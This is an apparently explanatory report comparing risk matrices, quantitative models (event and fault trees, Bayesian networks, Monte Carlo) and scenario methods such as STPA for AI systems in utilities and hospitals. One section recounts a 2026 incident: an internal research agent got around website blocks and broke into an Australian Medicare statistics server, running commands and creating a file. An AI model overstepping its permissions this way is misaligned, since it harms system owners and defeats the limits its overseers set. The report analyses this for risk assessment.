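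The likelihood of a pump failure is easier to estimate. If utilities have run 500 pumps of one design for ten years and recorded 25 failures, the rate is 0.005 per pump per year, with a 95% interval from about 0.003 to 0.007, all of it within row 3. The next pump of that design will wear out in the same ways. Engineers also know that grit, heat and running dry shorten a pump's life, so they can adjust the rate if they install one somewhere hotter.

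How much an AI system differs from the pump depends on its job. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that established probabilistic methods assume engineers can identify in advance the ways a system might fail. The paper considers this a poor fit for large language models, which work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. A demand-forecasting model is much closer to the pump, because the operator learns the true demand the next day and can collect 365 results a year, though few of them will cover the rare conditions that matter most.

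### Severity changes with the people and settings around the AI

An engineer can use a water main's size and location to estimate how much damage a burst would cause, but the harm from a wrong AI output also depends on how the output is used. If an AI only recommends which valves to close, an operator may notice that closing one would cut off a hospital's water, and refuse. If the AI controls the valves itself, the hospital loses its water. The same model makes the same error in both cases. Only its permissions differ, and a manager could change those in a minute. A severity rating is therefore valid only for the permissions the AI had when it was assessed.

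Severity also depends on how soon staff notice. Suppose a forecasting model starts to buy slightly too much reserve power, wasting €30,000 a day without setting off any alarm:

| Staff notice after | Loss | Severity rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | €30,000 | 1 |
| 10 days | €300,000 | 2 |
| 4 months | €3.6 million | 3 |

Anyone who needs the water will notice when a pump stops, but a model that has become slightly inaccurate keeps producing plausible numbers. An assessor therefore has to guess how long the fault will last as well as how much harm it will do each day.

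The guess gets harder as staff come to rely on the system, because people tend to check less carefully when a system has been right for years. If the utility's operators catch 99% of the 7.3 serious errors a year, about 0.07 get through. If they catch only 80%, about 1.5 get through, a twentyfold increase without any change in the model. Operators who have not set the valves by hand for years will also take longer to recover when the system fails completely. A good record can therefore raise both the likelihood and the severity of harm, while the assessor takes it as a reason to lower the rating.

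Some harms have no natural unit. If an AI system decides which districts lose power first in a shortage, it may treat some residents unfairly, and nobody agrees on how to value that harm in euros. Gasiola and colleagues report that the European Commission concluded in its impact assessment for the AI Act that effects on fundamental rights could not be expressed in money. Courts sometimes do so anyway, and in one case the Commission had to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully sent abroad. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking such harms on an ordinal scale, based on which rights courts have decided outweigh others.

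### A breach that nobody had listed

The difficulties so far assume that the assessor knows which failure to rate. In June 2026, an AI agent caused an incident that may not have been on anyone's list of possible failures. Anthony Albanese recounted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) that OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model to look into public spending on medicine. Websites repeatedly blocked the agent, and it found a way around the blocks.

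*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Tom Williams, Information Age, 2026) details the incident using documents tabled in parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it moved on to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file.

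The direct damage seems to have been slight. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, taken credentials or deleted anything, and Albanese said the government did not believe the agent had accessed personal information, although the investigation was not finished.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching through billions of past agent runs. The company told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed an address for security tips from the public, where staff found the message the next day. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Albanese called both the delay and the manner of the notification unacceptable, and OpenAI then apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The government now plans an AI safety regulator (ABC News, *Australia to launch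 AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026) and "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

Services Australia could have had a row for "intruder exploits the statistics portal", and that row would have described the breach quite well. But an assessor would probably have rated it unlikely, reasoning that few people would bother to attack a site that mostly holds public spending figures. The agent was trying to get those figures, not to attack the site. A list of the agency's own AI systems would not have helped, because the agent belonged to a company on another continent.

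OpenAI would have had a different problem, which is how specifically to describe the risk. "Agent breaks into a government server while looking up statistics" is precise enough to rate, but it is hard to think of beforehand. A broader entry such as "Agent exceeds its authority online" is easy to think of, but no single severity fits because it covers everything from an unwanted form submission to a hospital network going down. Talbot's advice to describe each risk precisely may help assessors agree, but every added detail also narrows what the row covers.

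The likelihood depends on the choice of unit here too. If only a handful of OpenAI's billions of runs ended this way, the probability per run was far below the lowest row of any ordinary matrix, yet the breach happened. An assessor who checked the company's incident records in July would have found no trace of it, because the security team apparently had not yet discovered it. The severity depends on whose losses count. The breach was minor if we count only the damage to the portal, but not if we include a forensic investigation, a government taskforce and a new regulator.

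### Three ways to combine likelihood and severity

Even an assessor who has settled on both values still has to combine them, and the AI Act doesn't prescribe how. Gasiola and colleagues compare three main readings of its definition of risk:

- *Expected risk* works like expected loss, with any measure of severity in place of money. A system is high-risk if the total is above a threshold.
- *Balancing* starts from the expected risk but also weighs the benefits of the system's purpose, how much regulation would reduce the risk, and what regulation would cost companies and authorities.
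- *Severity-first* assessment asks how bad the harm could be, and considers probability only for systems where it could be very bad.

An expected-risk threshold, balancing and severity-first assessment can give different answers. The example below uses invented figures and leaves out the benefits each system is meant to provide. The expected-risk threshold for requiring controls is €100,000 a year. Balancing calls for controls if they save more than they cost. Severity-first assessment calls for them if the loss could reach €10 million, unless its probability turns out to be below 0.0001 a year.

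| | Dam gates | Demand forecasts | Billing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability per year | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Loss | €150 million | €9 million | €400,000 |
| Expected loss per year | €75,000 | €180,000 | €200,000 |
| Yearly saving and cost of controls | €67,500 and €20,000 | €90,000 and €50,000 | €100,000 and €150,000 |
| Controls under expected risk? | no | yes | yes |
| Controls under balancing? | yes | yes | no |
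| Controls under severity-first? | yes | no | no |
| Matrix score | 10 | 12 | 10 |

Each of the three systems avoids controls under at least one reading, so if their operators could each choose a reading, all three could report that their system needs no controls without changing any figures. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of choice "risk hacking". Companies have the opportunity to do it because the Act lets them assess for themselves whether a system on the high-risk list poses a significant risk. They could also use the choices described above, such as counting harm per interaction or treating zero observed failures as zero probability. The argument is based on incentives, not recorded cases. As a partial remedy, the paper recommends requiring probability estimates under several interpretations, so that a reviewer can see how much the result depends on the interpretation chosen.

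The paper also argues that the Act implies a severity-first approach combined with balancing. With some exceptions, the Act bans police from using live facial recognition and similar tools in public places, regardless of how often these tools cause harm. For systems on the high-risk list, probability matters only afterwards, when a company argues that its system is an exception. This interpretation is reasonable, although the Act's definition of risk does not put severity before probability.

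A severity-first approach is practical for infrastructure operators because likelihood is usually the weaker of the two estimates for AI, and they need to work on it only where a lot is at stake. They can also limit severity directly, for example by restricting how far the AI may open a dam gate, without knowing how often it will go wrong. An ordinal scale is enough for the first step. However, the approach overlooks small, frequent harms, such as those from the billing system, which has the largest expected loss of the three. Multiplying ranks comes closer to the expected-risk reading, so a team that fills in a standard matrix has chosen a reading, perhaps without realising it.

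### Do other methods avoid these problems?

Most of these difficulties affect every method, not just the matrix. An expected-loss calculation also needs a probability, and replacing a likelihood score of 3 with a probability of 0.004 would not add any evidence. A fault tree for the valve system would contain the same guess about cold spells or sensor faults, and no formula can include a failure that nobody has thought of. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, find no consensus on the best way to model AI risks and say that methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries have limited use for the most advanced systems.

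The matrix does have two weaknesses of its own. First, it doesn't record uncertainty. The pump and the AI gas valve could both be in row 3, the pump because 5,000 pump-years of records put it there, and the gas valve because 2,000 simulations weren't enough to rule that row out. The gas valve might actually belong in row 1. A manager reading the finished matrix can't tell the two cases apart, although they call for different responses. More testing could move the gas valve to a lower row, but would be largely wasted on the pump. The width of a row doesn't express this uncertainty, because it is the same for every hazard in the row.

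The second weakness is that ratings easily go out of date. A matrix records each rating but not the test results, permissions or model version behind it, so nobody can tell which ratings an update affects. Many organisations review their risk registers on a fixed schedule. If a utility reviews its register once a year and the supplier updates the model every month, a rating could describe a version that is eleven updates old. Jackson and colleagues explain that a Bayesian network, which links the probabilities of related events, lets analysts revise an estimate as new tests and incidents come in. Someone still has to enter the new results, but the network shows which estimates depend on them.

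Neither weakness comes from the categories themselves. Jackson and colleagues describe an adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment, which models the sequences of events that lead to harm. The adaptation also reports AI risks in bands, but it documents the assumptions and uncertainty behind each one. A utility could similarly add columns to its matrix for the plausible range of rows, the number and kind of tests, the model version and the AI's permissions. It could then review a rating whenever one of those entries changes instead of waiting for the annual meeting. This would cost little, but it would only work if the supplier told the utility about every change to the model.

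## What can quantitative risk models do that a matrix cannot?

A quantitative risk model calculates how often a harm will occur from the events that must precede it. With a matrix, an assessor has to judge the likelihood of "a bad AI forecast causes a power shortage" in one step. A quantitative model lets the assessor split that judgment into smaller questions, such as how often unusual weather occurs and how often the AI's forecasts fail in it. Some of these questions have good answers even when the original question does not. Engineers call this approach probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). According to Jackson and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first to use it on a large scale to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.

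### An event tree for a bad forecast

An event tree starts from one initiating event and branches wherever something can go right or wrong. Engineers use the frequency of the initiating event and the probability of each branch to calculate the frequency of every outcome.

Suppose a grid operator, different from the one in the earlier example, forecasts demand with an AI model. The figures here are invented. Twice a year, the weather falls outside the range of the model's training data, and the model then makes a bad error 10% of the time. Staff miss 20% of these errors, and 5% of the missed errors leave reserves short.

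| Outcome | Calculation | Times per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model copes | 2 × 0.9 | 1.8 |
| The model errs, staff notice | 2 × 0.1 × 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Staff miss the error, reserves are enough | 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.95 | 0.038 |
| Staff miss the error, reserves fall short | 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 | 0.002 |

The operator should expect a shortage of this kind about once in 500 years. Each probability must account for the branches before it. The 5%, for instance, must be the chance that reserves fall short in extreme weather, when power stations may also be freezing. If the engineers estimated the 5% from average winter days and the correct figure is 20%, the shortage is four times as frequent as they calculated.

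Now suppose the staff check each forecast against a second tool built on the same model. The two tools tend to be wrong together, so the staff miss 80% of bad errors instead of 20%, and the frequency of shortages rises to 0.008 a year, or once in 125 years. The beta factor describes this kind of dependence. On the five-by-five matrix, 0.002 and 0.008 are both in row 3, so the rating would not change. The tree shows both the fourfold rise and the branch that causes it.

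The tree also helps the operator choose a remedy. Its four numbers are multiplied together, so halving any one of them halves the frequency of shortages. The operator can choose the cheapest way to do this, whether that is retraining the model on old cold spells, improving the staff's checks or buying more reserve. The operator can also test the estimate without waiting 500 years, because the tree predicts a bad forecasting error about once in five years. Three such errors in two years would strongly suggest that the 10% is too low.

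### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. The failure is at the top, and engineers connect it to lower-level events through AND gates, where all the causes have to occur, and OR gates, where one is enough. They assign a probability to each basic event at the bottom and use these to calculate the probability of the failure at the top.

Engineers often use the two kinds of tree together, with a fault tree supplying the failure probability of a safeguard in an event tree (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*). In the example, reserves might fall short because a backup generator doesn't start (3%) or because its fuel supply freezes (2%). If these failures are independent, the OR gate gives 1 − (0.97 × 0.98), which is about the 5% in the event tree. If the operator had two independent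 generators and needed only one, an AND gate would multiply their probabilities of not starting, giving 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009.

Fault trees also show minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that cause the failure being analyzed. If an independent second forecast is used as a check, an error goes unnoticed only when both forecasts are wrong in the same direction, so the cut set contains two events. If both tools use the same model, a single gap in its training data can be enough to cause an unnoticed error. *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) describes formal languages for querying these trees. Engineers can use them to check whether two parts depend on a common cause, what else would have to fail if one part has already failed, and whether a probability stays below a set limit. They can't get these answers from a matrix because it doesn't include causes.

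An AI model's failure can be one of the basic events. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) includes one in a fault tree for a malfunctioning proximity alert. One basic event covers random hardware failures, and another covers inadequate performance by a machine-learning component. The second has its own "budget" of failure probability. A grid operator could set a budget in the same way. If it will accept one shortage in 1,000 years and can't improve the other branches, the model may err badly at most 5% of the time in unusual weather (2 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001). The operator can write that figure into a contract and test for it, though the test would need to cover many periods of unusual weather.

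A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which events influence others. Engineers enter each event's probability under every combination of the events that influence it. They can then calculate the probability of any event given what is already known. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) notes that Bayesian networks generalise fault trees, so a team can convert a fault tree into a network and then add influences that make an event more or less likely without determining it. In the grid example, arrows from "extreme cold" could lead to both "model errs" and "generator doesn't start".

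Bayesian networks are also easy to update. Suppose the engineers give their 10% error estimate the same weight as ten observed spells of unusual weather, one of which produced a bad error. Four more spells occur over the next two years, and the model makes a bad error in two of them. The updated error estimate is (1 + 2) ÷ (10 + 4), or about 21%, which raises the estimated frequency of shortages from 0.002 to 0.0043 a year. The network carries the change through to every other estimate that depends on the model's error rate.

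Bayesian networks need a large number of inputs. An event with three yes-or-no influences needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they need an extension to represent feedback. For example, staff who trust an AI model may check it less, miss more of its errors and so go on trusting it.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Monte Carlo simulation lets the engineers in the example enter a range for the model's error rate, since they don't know that it is exactly 10%. A computer picks a random value from the range for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The output shows how often each result came up. According to Boise State's *Module 5*, Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann invented the method to simulate chain reactions in uranium for the Manhattan Project.

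Suppose the engineers are 90% sure that each input lies within these ranges:

| Input | Middle value | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spells of unusual weather per year | 2 | 1–4 |
| Model errs badly | 10% | 3.3–30% |
| Staff miss the error | 20% | 10–40% |
| Staff miss the error, check built on the same model | 80% | 70–91% |
| Reserves fall short | 5% | 1.7–15% |

If each input follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) and the inputs are independent, the results are:

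| Shortages per year | Independent check | Check built on the same model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Middle value | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| 90% range | 0.0003–0.013 | 0.0015–0.044 |
| Average | 0.0037 | 0.014 |
| Chance that the true frequency is above 0.01 | 7% | 41% |

The averages are well above the middle values because the ranges extend much further upwards than downwards. Suppose an average shortage costs €30 million. Going by the middle values, an independent check prevents 0.006 shortages a year, which is worth €180,000. Going by the averages, it prevents about 0.01, which is worth €300,000. An operator that ignored its uncertainty and used the middle values would wrongly turn down a check costing €250,000 a year.

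The last row of the table is useful to a manager who has to keep shortages below one in 100 years. Both middle values meet that limit, but with the check built on the same model, there is a 41% chance that the operator is exceeding it. A matrix would hide this difference because it would put both in row 3.

The ranges also show where better information would help most. On a logarithmic scale, the model's error rate and the reserves each contribute about 36% of the uncertainty in the result, while the weather and the staff each contribute 14%. Testing the model on more cold spells would therefore narrow the range of the result more than studying weather records would. This is a simple sensitivity analysis, which examines how much the output depends on each input.

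The assumption that the inputs are independent is questionable, since engineers who are too optimistic about the model may also be too optimistic about their reserves. With the independent check, setting every input to the top of its range gives 0.072 shortages a year, 36 times the middle value, but multiplying worst cases is right only if the inputs are perfectly correlated. The truth is probably somewhere between independence and perfect correlation. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current AI risk models assume independence, though it is rarely justified. Estimating the correlations takes a lot of work because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten.

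### A curve instead of a coloured cell

A loss exceedance curve plots the probability that losses in a period will exceed each amount. An operator can compare the curve with its risk tolerance, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines as a level of risk, set in advance, that an organisation, regulator or society finds acceptable. To make the comparison, the operator has to state its tolerance as a second curve showing the highest acceptable probability for each size of loss, whereas a matrix leaves the tolerance implicit in its colours.

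To draw the curve, the engineers need the spread of possible losses as well as the frequency of shortages. Suppose every shortage costs at least €1 million, 40% cost more than €10 million, 5% cost more than €100 million and 0.2% cost more than €1 billion. Multiplying these shares by the average frequencies gives four points on each curve:

| Yearly chance of losing more than | Independent check | Check built on the same model | Tolerance |
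| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €1 million | 0.37% | 1.4% | 2% |
| €10 million | 0.15% | 0.55% | 0.5% |
| €100 million | 0.019% | 0.069% | 0.05% |
| €1 billion | 0.0007% | 0.003% | 0.005% |

The operator is within its tolerance at every loss level with the independent check, but slightly over it for losses above €10 million and above €100 million when the check is built on the same model. A manager can therefore see which losses to work on. The operator might bring the curve back under the line without changing the AI by arranging emergency power imports that keep most shortages small.

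The loss exceedance curve shows the tail risk that a matrix's single severity rank leaves out, although the points furthest along the curve are based on the least data. It can also combine hazards, which a matrix can't. A simulation that includes all of a utility's event trees adds up the losses in each simulated year, and if it includes the shared causes, it also shows how often bad events coincide. Krisper recommends replacing the matrix with this whole process of estimating ranges, running simulations, and then comparing the curve with the organisation's appetite for risk. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) similarly explains how to estimate cybersecurity risks in the context of a stated appetite and tolerance.

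### PRA for AI, and its return to bands

General-purpose AI systems can fail in far more ways than engineers can list in advance. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of PRA for such systems, with a spreadsheet workbook for carrying it out.

1. *Set the scope.* The assessors record the system's version, their access to it, the period they are assessing and their assumptions about its safeguards. They also choose how deep the assessment will go.
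2. *Look for hazards aspect by aspect.* The framework divides a system into its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its "affordances" (what it can reach and act on) and the parts of society it could affect. The assessors take one aspect at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level with the rest unchanged, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from the system doing something too well as well as harm from doing it badly.
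3. *Trace risk pathways.* They write out the steps from the aspect to the harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the damage, and estimate the probability of each step given the ones before.
4. *Rate each scenario with rubrics.* The assessors choose one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, using tables of reference examples. The second-highest likelihood level, for instance, includes getting heads on seven coin tosses in a row. In a team, they first rate separately, then discuss large disagreements and keep the highest estimate that still seems justified.
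5. *Produce a report card.* The workbook converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9 and shows the highest for each group of aspects. Two further outputs count the scenarios at each combination of levels and preserve the reasoning behind every rating.

Suppose an operator applied this to an AI agent that forecasts demand and recommends how much reserve to buy. Under affordances, the assessors would imagine the agent buying reserves without anyone's approval. Under harm through incompetence, they would imagine it failing to foresee a cold spell. Under harm through competence, they might imagine it cutting the cost of reserves so effectively that it leaves almost no margin. Many teams would miss this last harm if they listed only malfunctions.

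The table that converts severity and likelihood into a risk level is a matrix, as Wisakanto and colleagues say themselves, and it has some of the usual faults. Severity level 1 covers damage from $10 million to $200 million, and level 2 from $200 million to $7 billion. The top likelihood level covers probabilities from 1 in 10 upwards, and the next one down covers 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. Take two scenarios near the edges of these bands:

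| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 0.9 | 0.011 |
| Damage | $190 million | $210 million |
| Expected loss | $171 million | $2.3 million |
| Risk level | 4 | 5 |

The smaller risk gets the higher level, although the other is 74 times as large. Range compression also recurs, because at severity level 1 the top two likelihood levels both lead to risk level 4, which therefore covers expected losses from $100,000 to at least $200 million. In the grid example, 0.002 and 0.008 shortages a year fall in the same likelihood level, so switching to a check built on the same model would again leave the rating unchanged. And because the report card keeps only the highest level in each group, it shows thirty scenarios at level 4 the same way as one.

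Wisakanto and colleagues defend bands by arguing that precise probabilities for unprecedented events would be spurious. That is a good reason to report a range, but the range doesn't need fixed boundaries. The assessors already estimate probabilities for the steps of each pathway, so an operator could keep those numbers in the log, simulate with them, and use the risk levels only as a summary. The framework is still better than an ordinary matrix for finding hazards, and it requires assessors to write down their reasons. It is unknown whether different teams would reach similar ratings with it. The workbook was still in early user testing when the paper appeared, and its developers warn that estimates for unprecedented events may not be perfectly reproducible.

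### Open problems in AI risk modelling

Jackson and colleagues (2026) compare two ways to quantify the risks of advanced AI. Their paper covers catastrophic misuse, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons, and some cases of humans losing control of an AI system. Its lessons for a power company or a hospital are therefore indirect.

In Murray and colleagues' method, analysts choose representative attack scenarios and divide each into how often someone attempts it, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage follows. They first use past incidents to estimate these figures for attacks without AI. Experts then look at an AI model's test results and judge how much the model would change each figure. A Monte Carlo simulation combines these estimates into a range for the expected damage per year.

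Earlier in 2026, Jackson and several co-authors had proposed modelling a whole class of threats with one Bayesian network instead of following individual attacks. The network includes defences as well as attackers' abilities, and estimates whether a threat has crossed a limit that should trigger a response, such as pausing a model's release. Scenario models give more detail about which step to block, but the network better represents how causes depend on one another.

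Participants in the workshop behind the paper expected the field to need several models. Two models can give very different estimates of yearly damage and still both show that one safeguard is worth more than another, which may be enough to make a decision. In the grid example, a second team might estimate six spells of unusual weather a year instead of two. Every result would triple, but an independent check would still cut shortages by the same proportion.

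Both approaches lack good inputs. Benchmarks measure whether a model has an ability, not how often its use will lead to harm. Incident reports are selective and seldom record what the AI contributed. The remaining source is expert elicitation, a structured process for getting probabilities from specialists, but few people know both the subject and how AI is changing it. Some researchers have used language models in place of the experts. The models' estimates can be coherent and can agree well with human estimates, but Jackson and colleagues consider it circular to have AI systems estimate the risks of AI systems.

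Validating AI risk models is even harder. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes in AI risk models haven't happened, and the models are meant to prevent them. Analysts can test parts of a model, for instance with a trial that measures how much an AI system helps novice hackers, and check whether small changes in uncertain inputs overturn the conclusion.

A grid operator is better placed on most of these points because it has weather records, daily forecast errors and logs of how often staff corrected the model, and it can rerun old cold spells through the current version. Benchmarks are a problem for it too, though, because a supplier's average accuracy figure is a poor guide to the model's accuracy in weather that is new to it.

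### Invented inputs and false precision

An obvious objection is that people make up the numbers. The 0.002 is the product of four estimates, at least two of which are close to guesses. Even established industries borrow figures. In *Reliability of Quantitative risk analysis through an industrial case study*, Attia and Sinha used one of the oil and gas industry's most widely used risk models to examine an offshore gas platform, and the model's failure probabilities were based on generic failure frequencies. Analysts who work separately on the same facility can reach results that differ by orders of magnitude, especially if they leave out their uncertainty.

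Touzet and colleagues favour quantification but warn of "quantitative bias", the tendency to give figures too much weight even when their accuracy is doubtful. For example, a manager who would probably recognise "unlikely" as an opinion may treat "0.002 a year" as a measurement.

The usual reply is to show the ranges, because "between 0.0003 and 0.013" is hard to mistake for a measurement. Sensitivity analysis also helps, by showing whether the decision would be the same anywhere within a guess's range. If it would, the guess does little harm. With the other inputs at their middle values, an independent check costing €50,000 a year is worth buying if the model errs badly at least 2.8% of the time. That threshold is below the bottom of the engineers' range, so they don't need to settle whether the error rate is 5% or 15%.

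Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow. A team can test for this by asking its engineers for 90% ranges on 20 questions with known answers, such as past peaks in demand. A well-calibrated engineer's ranges should contain about 18 of the answers. If they contain only 14, and the ranges in the event tree are too narrow to the same degree, the true 90% range for shortages with the independent check runs from 0.0001 to 0.037 a year, and the chance of breaking the one-in-100-years limit is 18%, not 7%. The team can then train the engineers with feedback until their ranges are wide enough. Touzet and colleagues also recommend diverse panels and formal procedures such as the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own.

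These replies work only for analysts who follow them. Alexander, of the University of York, observes that defenders of quantitative risk assessment rely on distinguishing good assessments from bad ones, and that this is itself hard. A manager may find it harder to spot a bad assumption in a simulation with 10,000 runs than in a coloured grid.

### Do quantified assessments lead to better decisions?

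Direct evidence is scarce, as it is for matrices. *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis* (Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers, 2017) reviewed the research and found that several industries use quantitative risk analysis widely, but that academics have studied its validity much less. In *Conclusions*, the last chapter of a book on the method, Aven (2012) concluded that such assessments do not in general give consistent results or measure what they are meant to, though some do under certain conditions, depending partly on the purpose of the assessment.

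Touzet and colleagues are more positive, saying that risk modelling partly explains the large safety gains in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They also cite work on finance and insurance as showing that it reduces risk. But these industries also changed their equipment, training and regulation over the same decades, so we can't tell from their records how much the models contributed.

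Some advocates favor quantitative models because executives can compare a cyber risk in dollars with the other risks they manage. Kovrr's *Quantified Cyber Risk Through an ERM Lens in NIST IR 8286*, a blog post by a company that sells cyber-risk estimates, quotes NIST guidance as preferring quantitative methods, but notes that the guidance ties this preference more to governance than to technical accuracy.

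The better argument for quantification, at least for now, is that its mistakes are easier to find. If an operator's event tree predicts one bad forecasting error every five years and three occur in the first two years, the engineers know which number to correct. Nobody could check a likelihood rank of 3 for "AI causes a shortage" against events within a single career.

### Sequences that nobody modelled

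An event tree covers only the sequences someone drew. The one above begins with unusual weather, but a faulty software update, a broken sensor or an attacker could cause a shortage on a mild day. If such sequences add another 0.01 shortages a year, the true total is 0.012, six times the modelled figure, and halving the modelled risk would reduce the total by only 8%.

Krisper, a firm critic of the matrix, concedes that missing factors are hard to deal with in both matrices and quantitative models. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that many current AI risk models may in effect give only lower bounds because they leave factors out. A lower bound is still useful for comparing an independent check with one built on the same model, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe, because safety depends on the total frequency, including whatever the team left out.

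Missing a sequence of events is in one respect more dangerous in a quantitative model than in a matrix, because a loss exceedance curve that stays below the tolerance line looks like a complete answer. An operator can allow for missing sequences by leaving a gap between the curve and the line, and by adding a branch to the model whenever an incident reveals a new sequence. To find sequences before they cause an incident, the operator needs methods that don't depend on probabilities, such as stress tests or system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which searches a system's control actions and feedback for hazards.

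## What can scenario-based methods do when probabilities are unknown?

A hospital that buys an AI system to warn staff about deteriorating patients may not know how often it will fail on its own wards. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk* (2021), an MIT thesis, argues that teams using a risk matrix overlook hazards they can't quantify. The hospital can still work out how a failure would reach a patient and what would stop it. Four methods help with this, and none needs a probability.

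| Method | Starting point | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STPA | The losses to prevent, and who controls what | Unsafe actions, their causes and safety requirements |
| Bow-tie diagram | One critical event | A one-page map of causes, consequences and safeguards |
| Stress test | A severe condition, assumed to have happened | Whether the service survives, and what runs out first |
| Safety case | A claim that the system is safe enough for a stated use | An argument with evidence that others can dispute |

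### A control loop on a hospital ward

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STPA for systems that can cause harm without anything breaking. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) explains that when software causes an accident, it has usually done exactly what its developers intended, in a situation where that was unsafe. Engineers who use STPA therefore treat safety as a control problem. Following the *STPA Handbook*, they decide which losses to prevent, draw a diagram of who controls what, look for control actions that could be unsafe, and work out what could cause those actions.

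In this invented example, the loss is a patient's death or lasting injury because treatment came too late. The hazard is that a patient deteriorates without the staff knowing. The control loop runs as follows:

1. Nurses measure each patient's pulse, breathing, blood pressure and oxygen level, and enter the results in the electronic record.
2. Every 15 minutes, the AI uses the record to calculate each patient's risk of deteriorating.
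3. If the risk is above a threshold, the AI sends an alert to the nurse's phone.
4. The nurse examines the patient and, if necessary, calls a doctor, who changes the treatment.
5. The next measurements show how the patient has responded.

The alert is the AI's control action, and the measurements are its feedback. Hospital managers form a second loop above this one. They set the alert threshold and receive monthly figures on how many alerts were false.

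Each controller acts on a model of the thing it controls, which Leveson calls a process model, and many accidents begin when that model is wrong. The AI's process model consists of the latest entries in the record, while the nurse's includes how the patient looked an hour ago and whether the phone has buzzed since.

The team then checks each control action for four kinds of unsafe behaviour. For the alert, it might find these:

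| Kind | Example on the ward |
| --- | --- |
| Not given | A patient is deteriorating and no alert arrives |
| Given wrongly | An alert for a stable patient draws the nurse away from one who needs help |
| Too early or too late | The nurse finds no symptoms yet and dismisses the alert, or the alert arrives when the patient is already critical |
| Stopped too soon or kept too long | The alert ends after one normal reading although the patient is still getting worse, or it continues after a doctor has taken over and hides newer alerts |

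### From causes to requirements

An alert can be missing because the model misjudges the patient's measurements, but the team also has to ask how this could happen if everything worked as designed. Suppose a nurse is reassured by the lack of alerts and postpones a patient's next measurements to help someone sicker. The AI keeps using the old results, calculates a low risk and sends no alert. The patient gets worse although the software has no fault. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard.

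The team turns each cause into a requirement:

| Cause | Safety requirement |
| --- | --- |
| The AI uses old measurements | If any measurement is more than four hours old, the screen shows "no current assessment" instead of a risk score |
| Nurses take silence as reassurance | Nurses measure every patient at set times, with or without an alert |
| The patient has moved and the alert goes to the old ward | An alert that nobody acknowledges within five minutes goes to the nurse in charge of the patient's current ward |
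| One normal reading cancels the alert | The alert stays active until a clinician has examined the patient |
| Managers raise the threshold to reduce false alarms | Managers review missed cases before and after any change |

The hospital can test whether it meets these requirements without knowing how often each cause occurs. With only a matrix row for "AI misses a deteriorating patient", it might well have bought a more accurate model, which would not have helped with old measurements. The requirements can also create new problems. For example, keeping alerts active for longer could make newer ones harder to notice, so the team has to check the revised design for the same four kinds of unsafe action.

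### Recent uses of STPA on AI

In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) analyzed AI that helps clinicians diagnose disease. They examined five control actions and found 12 ways these could be unsafe, along with 22 scenarios that could lead to them. In one scenario, the AI's explanation is technically correct but doesn't match how the clinician thinks about the case, so the clinician misreads it.

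One of the resulting guidelines is to tell clinicians when different methods of explaining the AI's diagnosis disagree. The researchers tried this on 40 images of moles and melanomas, treating agreement of 0.4 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a sign of risk. But two methods that highlight the important parts of an image had an average agreement of 0.13, so a warning based on them would appear for most images, and clinicians would probably learn to ignore it. The paper's example of a worrying case, an unusual mole with an agreement score of 0.363, was well above that average. The requirement that came out of STPA was sensible, but the hospital would need measurements to know whether this warning meets it. Hagiwara and colleagues have not yet tested the interface with clinicians.

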